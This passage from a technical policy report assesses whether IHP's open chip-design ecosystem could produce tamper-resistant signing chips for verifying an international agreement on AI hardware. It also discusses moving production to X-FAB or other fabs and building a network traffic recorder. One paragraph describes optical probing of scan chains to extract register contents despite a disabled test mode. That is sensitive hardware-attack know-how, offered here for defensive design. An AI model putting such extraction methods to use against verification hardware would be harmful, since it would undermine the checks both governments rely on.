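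Metal filling means adding small, unconnected pieces of metal to keep each layer flat during polishing. It is routine, but it changes the design files after the designers have finished. Inspectors would need the filled version and have to confirm that none of the added pieces formed a working connection.

The test circuits pose a greater danger. They link the chip's registers, its smallest stores of data, into a chain that a testing machine can read. Henkes and colleagues examined such chains in a simple interface chip made by IHP and in a programmable chip from Intel. They used light to observe activity in the silicon, which let them locate particular registers and extract their contents, even where access to the test mode was restricted or disabled. A state with a good laboratory could try the same attack on a verification chip in one of its own data centres, so permanently disabling the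 test mode would not be enough. The protective enclosure would have to erase the key before anyone reached the silicon.

HEP therefore proved that the processor and most of the design process can be open. It did not produce a chip that a treaty could use, because a signing chip depends most on the two missing parts.

### Later open security work at IHP

The HEP team went on to a third version of its chip with a protected encryption circuit, and planned a later one with the open kit. A follow-up project, DI-SIGN-HEP, is based on Caliptra, the open root of trust that the flexHEG designers also recommend. In related work, IHP is adding industrial-quality security blocks to its open platform, according to a release on the German science news service idw. Access appears limited to eligible users. If the blocks include a good random-number generator and both governments are allowed to read the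 blocks' files, they could fill one of HEP's two gaps. DI-SIGN-HEP does not appear to have announced a finished security chip.

Other groups have used the open kit for general designs. Tiny Tapeout's *First experimental tapeout on IHP SG13G2 process* describes a test chip with 24 small circuits, including several RISC-V processors, and all of the chip's files are public. The project shows that people outside IHP can take a fully open design as far as submitting it for production, though none of the circuits is a security chip.

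### Could IHP make prototypes for X-FAB?

IHP could make the first few thousand signing chips, and another fab could then make them in volume. The open circuit description would be easy to move, but the layout would be hard to move because each fab has its own design rules and cell library, and the random-number generator and permanent memory depend closely on the process. X-FAB tells investors that moving one of its products to another foundry often takes as much work as developing it again, and a move from IHP to X-FAB could take almost as much.

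A prototype from IHP could show that the logic and the signing software worked, and laboratories in both countries could attack it. But tests on it would reveal little about the security of X-FAB's memory or what X-FAB's employees might do to the masks, so the two states would have to repeat the physical attacks and inspections on chips from the production line.

X-FAB has announced plans to license IHP's 130 nm germanium technology and offer it to customers who need larger quantities, which could shorten the work. If X-FAB's French line used the same transistors and standard cells as IHP, engineers could reuse more of the layout and their analysis of the library, though the wiring above the transistors might still differ. X-FAB would also have to publish its version of the design kit, or at least open it to both governments, to keep the benefit of IHP's openness.

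Infineon could make the same open design on its older Dresden lines, or a 28 nm fab such as ST's in Crolles could make it if the two states wanted much smaller chips. Choosing the volume producer early would save work, because the designers could build the memory and random-number generator for that producer's process from the start.

IHP might also help with the traffic recorder, which neither it nor X-FAB could make alone. The recorder needs a receiver for signals of 25 gigabits a second or more per lane. Ordinary 130 nm transistors are too slow, but IHP's germanium transistors are fast enough and are already used in optical communications. IHP could perhaps make a simple receiver that split each lane into slower streams for a recorder made by GlobalFoundries or ST. At 130 nm, with few transistors and no stored program, the receiver would be among the easier parts of the system to inspect.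 The newest network links would be harder to handle, because their receivers depend on digital error correction that needs a finer node. IHP could also make only enough receivers for a small trial, after which another factory would have to take over.
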